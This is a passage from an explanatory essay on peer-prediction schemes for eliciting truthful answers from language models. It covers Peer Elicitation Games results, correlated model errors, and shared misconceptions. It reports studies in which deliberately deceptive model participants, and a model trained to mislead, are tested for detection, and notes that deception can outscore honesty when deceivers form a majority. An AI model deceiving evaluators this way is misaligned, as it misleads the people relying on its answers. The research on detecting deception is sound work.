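The discriminators get no reward for always giving the same label. If both call every answer correct, each table has a 4 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, so both determinants are 0. But if one discriminator reverses all its labels, both determinants become −4 and the reward is still 16. Chen and colleagues discourage this by keeping each discriminator close to its starting behaviour.

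These are the accuracies on four tests. The first column shows the best of the three discriminators before the game, and the others show majority votes:

| Test | Best single model | Consensus game | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 77.5% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 59.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 16.5% | 22.5% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the gain of roughly 10 points over other ways of combining the models on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The gain over using the best model alone is 4 points on ARC-Challenge and 8 on MMLU. The weaker models improved most. On ARC-Challenge, one of the DeepSeek models went from 57.2% to 86.2%, while the Qwen model went from 82.9% to 85.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from weak models moving toward a strong one. Every result on GPQA is below the 25% expected from guessing among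 its four options.

### When the models share a misconception

Models that learned from similar text can agree because they learned the same falsehood. Suppose the two informants from the first example read the same study instead of different ones. Each report is still right 80% of the time, but the two reports now always match, so the average peer-prediction score rises from 0.07 to 0.69.

Now suppose one informant also learns the truth from a flawless trial, while the other still repeats the study. A third party who expects the truth from the first informant will predict a matching report with 80% confidence. Reporting the truth then earns 0.19 on average, and repeating the study earns 0.47. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only deviations based on a participant's own private answer, not deviations by a participant that also knows what the others believe.

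The proof for Peer Elicitation Games assumes that the discriminators' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the discriminators run separately, but separate models can still have learned the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong option. In an extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

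Qiu and colleagues considered the related objection that peer prediction might only measure how similar an answer is to the majority's. They repeated the deception tests with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, so neither group had a majority. They also tested the misleading question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained with human feedback. In both cases, smaller experts still tended to detect deception better, and Qiu and colleagues concluded that the method does not depend on similarity alone.

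These experiments answer the objection about similarity, but they don't test sincere errors that most participants share. The closest test varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, a participant generally scored higher by being honest, even when the other three were deceptive. A misconception shared by most participants could have the same effect as a dishonest majority.

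Another reply is theoretical. An informed participant should be better at predicting uninformed participants than they are at predicting it. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? Most people say three, but the answer is four, because travelling around the larger circle adds a rotation. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, and its author got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can predict that others will say three, but those who say three don't expect anyone to say four.

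A written answer can use this advantage. In the treatment example, the informed participant could write, "It works, although a well-known study says it doesn't." The expert can then predict the other informant's report with certainty, which scores 0.69. But "A well-known study says it doesn't work" also scores 0.69. Adding the truth raises the score only if it helps the expert predict another informed participant.

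Such participants often exist. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So some model had the right answer, though perhaps by luck, on about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong. The benchmark tested only majority voting, so we don't know whether peer prediction would have found those answers.

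On other questions, there is no informed minority. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested were wrong on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of these may be errors in the answer key. Where the key is right, a score based only on the models' answers could not reward the correct answer, because no model gave it.

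*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a similar limitation. Several models answer a question and produce a joint final answer. The weight of each earlier answer in training depends on how well it predicts the joint answer, even if the joint answer repeats a misconception.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the slides that a participant has no incentive to report information it knows no one else has. They suggest using a large and diverse group, so that no participant can be sure that it alone has a piece of information, but they call this a heuristic and not a robust solution. They also propose adding people, who could contribute knowledge the models lack.
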